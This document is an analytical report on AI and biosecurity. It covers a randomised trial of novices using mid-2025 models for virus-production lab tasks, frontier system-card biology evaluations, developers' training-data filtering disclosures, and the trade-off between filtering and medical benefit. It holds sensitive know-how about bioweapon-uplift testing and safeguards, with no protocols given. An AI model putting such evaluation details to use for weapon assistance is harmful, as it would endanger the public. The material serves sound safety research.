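Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tried to measure how much models help people with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous requests, were off.

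The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that researchers use in gene therapy. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether a person completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so, as did five of the 76 without access. The table compares those rates with the rates the team had assumed when planning the trial and with a forecast by subject experts and people with a record of accurate predictions.

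| Completed the core tasks | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Both groups did far worse than anyone had expected. The forecasters could still be right that models roughly double the success rate (27.0/12.0 = 2.25), because so few people finished that the trial could hardly measure the ratio. The ratio's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have been anything from a large hindrance to a large benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

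In one task, growing cells, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. Participants with models also succeeded about six days sooner.

Assembling DNA went less well. The models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so although people who used them made their first requests sooner, they were no more likely to ask for the right things.

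After seeing how few people had finished, the team combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. The estimate is that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 10 in 100 beginners would complete a task using the internet alone, about 14 would complete it using the internet and a language model, though the true number could plausibly be from 7 to 26. The estimated probability that the effect is positive is about 86%. Multiplying 1.42 by itself for each task in a sequence would overstate the effect, since the same analysis gives only 1.32 for completing all three core tasks.

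The team also divided the work into smaller steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. This suggests models help beginners get started and progress further, which could matter more to someone who has more than eight weeks.

Participants with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This fits the idea that people learn handling and sterile technique better by watching than by reading. Those with models became less convinced over time that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped.

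### What the trial leaves open

The trial does not show that current models are safe. Participants used systems from mid-2025, and GPT-5 became available to them only in the last few weeks of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do, especially when connected to other tools. Users may also get better at working with models. Participants had four hours of training with language models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone may not improve results.

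It also does not show that beginners could carry out an attack. The team provided the laboratory and the materials, split the process into separate tasks and simplified some of them. A real attacker would have to obtain everything and carry out the whole process.

The trial is even weaker evidence about filtering, because developers had probably already filtered the training data of some of the models. OpenAI has said that it filtered GPT-4o's training text for material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and participants could use OpenAI's GPT-4 series. They could also use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, whose system card O'Brien and colleagues list among the documents in which developers mention filtering. The trial therefore compared access to a mixture of models, filtered to an unknown degree, with access to no model.

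The models helped most clearly with growing cells, an ordinary technique that biology students learn. A filter aimed at specialised virology would probably leave much of what a model knows about growing cells, so a filtered model might have helped almost as much. Assembling DNA called for more technical advice, but the models made so many mistakes there that a filter would have had little useful knowledge to remove. As models improve, filtering might make more difference than it would have in 2025.

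To measure the value of a filter, researchers would need a third group using a filtered model that was otherwise identical to the unfiltered one. They would also need far more people. If models raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 9.2%, a factor of about 1.4, the standard formula for comparing two proportions gives roughly 1,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap between a filtered and an unfiltered model would presumably be smaller, and so even harder to detect.

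### Biology in recent system cards

O'Brien and colleagues quote warnings that three AI developers issued in 2025. Google DeepMind wrote that a revision of Gemini might soon reach the level at which it gives novices harmful help. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain or use biological weapons. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry. Anthropic and OpenAI called their decisions precautionary.

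Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) distinguishes two levels of danger. A model at the first level could significantly help people with basic technical training produce and use known chemical or biological weapons. A model at the second could replace the rare specialists whom a well-funded team would need to develop new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as having reached the first level, though it admits that this is hard to judge with full confidence. It concludes that the model has not reached the second.

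Several results are far above what the small filtered models could achieve.

| Test | Claude Opus 5 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 59% | Experts averaged 22% |
| Two long virology tasks | 0.80 and 0.87 | Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable |
| Designing RNA sequences | Above the 75th percentile | 57 human specialists |
| Predicting whether altered shells of a harmless virus assemble | More accurate | A simple use of ESM-2 |

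Maiwald and colleagues used the design of the protein model ESM-2 in their filtering experiments. Opus 5 did better on the last test without help from a protein model. If that holds for other viruses, removing viral data from specialised protein models will achieve less, because general language models could supply some of the missing ability. The evidence so far comes from one harmless virus and a fairly easy comparison.

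High scores on biology tests don't show how much a model would help a beginner. Models were already beating experts on these tests in 2025, and Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for that reason, yet the beginners who used them gained little. The team suggests that beginners, unlike experts, often can't spot a wrong answer or work out what to ask next.

Anthropic also found that tests can mislead. Opus 5 scored about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model, on most of the automated biology tests. Anthropic then gave both models 24 hours to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. Opus 5 delivered 17 in one attempt, after giving up on part of the goal, and none in another, because it kept checking its own work. Anthropic treated this as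 evidence that Opus 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 at long scientific projects, though the evidence comes from three runs.

Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Opus 5 because it judged the model no more dangerous than Mythos 5. Its conclusion about Opus 5 therefore depends mainly on automated tests and the comparison with Mythos 5. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, urges the company to run more evaluations with people and to involve third parties in designing tests and judging the risk.

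These findings strengthen the case for filtering in one way, since a model that could help a beginner has more knowledge worth removing. They also show that Anthropic currently relies on other safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block certain biology tasks. For Opus 5, the company lists classifiers that screen conversations in real time, rewards for reporting weaknesses, and security against theft of the model. It considers the remaining risk of catastrophe low but not negligible.

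### What developers disclose about their filters

OpenAI has given the most specific public statement about filtering biology out of a released language model's training data. It writes in its *gpt-oss* model card that it reused GPT-4o's filters to screen the pretraining text for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on the same models, adds that the company cut several biology-related datasets by about half.

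Halving a dataset is mild compared with the filters in the published experiments. But the halving came on top of the filter, so the combined effect could be much greater. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell without knowing what the filter removed. The company also trained these models on text with a focus on science, which would tend to increase their knowledge of biology.

Other statements are vaguer. OpenAI says in the *GPT-5* system card that it uses classifiers to help keep harmful or sensitive content out of the training data, but that passage gives sexual material as its example and doesn't mention biology. Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods used to clean Opus 5's training data but doesn't name any subject, so it may or may not filter biology.

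O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that no developer had explained its filtering precisely. The disclosures for GPT-5 and Opus 5 give no reason to revise that finding, and the halved datasets at OpenAI are only a partial exception. The survey cited documents from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is too old to be evidence of what the makers of the leading open-weight models do in 2026.

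Among large companies, only Anthropic has reported scores for models trained with and without filtering, in a research post by Chen and colleagues. The team trained those models for the experiment, so the scores don't show how much biology is missing from any Claude model that people use.

In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of O'Brien's co-authors, blames companies' silence on competition and fear of copyright claims. She says the large developers "could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it".

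A company could publish the share of documents it removed, the filter's precision and recall, and the scores of two small models, one trained on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. These figures wouldn't reveal the sensitive text or identify the books and websites in the collection. Without a comparison between the two models, a low biology score could mean that the filter worked, that the model is simply weak at biology, or that it has learned to refuse.

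### What medicine would lose

The knowledge that a filter targets is useful mainly to specialists, many of whom work on preventing disease. Dawn Bloxwich's team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models. In *Artificial intelligence*, a 2026 Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times, she says that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. She expects any improvement in health from AI to bring some possibility of misuse.

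Anthropic makes the same point about virology in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, where it calls filtering "a blunt instrument". Anthropic considers it prohibitively expensive to train a second version of the largest models for a biosecurity laboratory. It has not used removable modules in any Claude model and is unsure whether it will.

If Hong and colleagues are right that experts benefit more from models than beginners do, removing specialised knowledge may take the most help away from experts, who can recognise a model's mistakes and build on its good suggestions. Most experts do legitimate work, but a few could be dangerous. A trained attacker would lose the same help but would also be the best able to manage without it.

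Filtering probably hurts ordinary patients and doctors less, since most health questions concern common illnesses. But no published study has measured how much worse a filtered model serves clinicians or public health workers.

Controlling the use of a model also has drawbacks. According to the Financial Times article, Anthropic's Fable model routes "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to the older Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer in those fields. A student with a harmless question may therefore get a weaker model's answer. Filtering only specialised knowledge out of the training data could let that student keep using the stronger model. However, a company can vet qualified researchers and restore their full service, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggests building on the rules that pharmaceutical companies already have for handling dangerous material.

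Nobody has the numbers needed to judge whether the benefit of filtering justifies the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that an attack would kill a million people and that a filter reduces the yearly chance of one by 1 in 10,000. The filter would save 100 lives a year on average. If it also delayed a vaccine or treatment long enough to cause 100 more deaths a year, there would be no net gain. A filter that reduced the chance by 1 in 1,000 would save 1,000 lives a year on average, and the same delay would then seem acceptable. Because an attack could be so destructive, even a small reduction in its probability can be worth a lot, but this calculation doesn't establish how large the reduction is.

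Experts disagree about how large the danger is. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, told the newspaper that he expects a serious shock involving AI and biology, possibly an attack, within a year. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, said that scientists have not agreed on the level of risk, though he thinks neither they nor policymakers are prepared.

Better testing will only partly settle the disagreement. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, which evaluates models for AI companies, says a jump in a model's biological ability is hard to detect without slow and expensive laboratory work. Steph Guerra of the research institute RAND adds that nobody can test the whole process, because that would mean letting someone build a weapon.

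It is much easier to study whether the filter's mistakes hinder medicine. Researchers could give vaccine developers and infectious-disease doctors filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, without telling them which was which, and compare the quality of their work. The trial wouldn't require any dangerous experiments.
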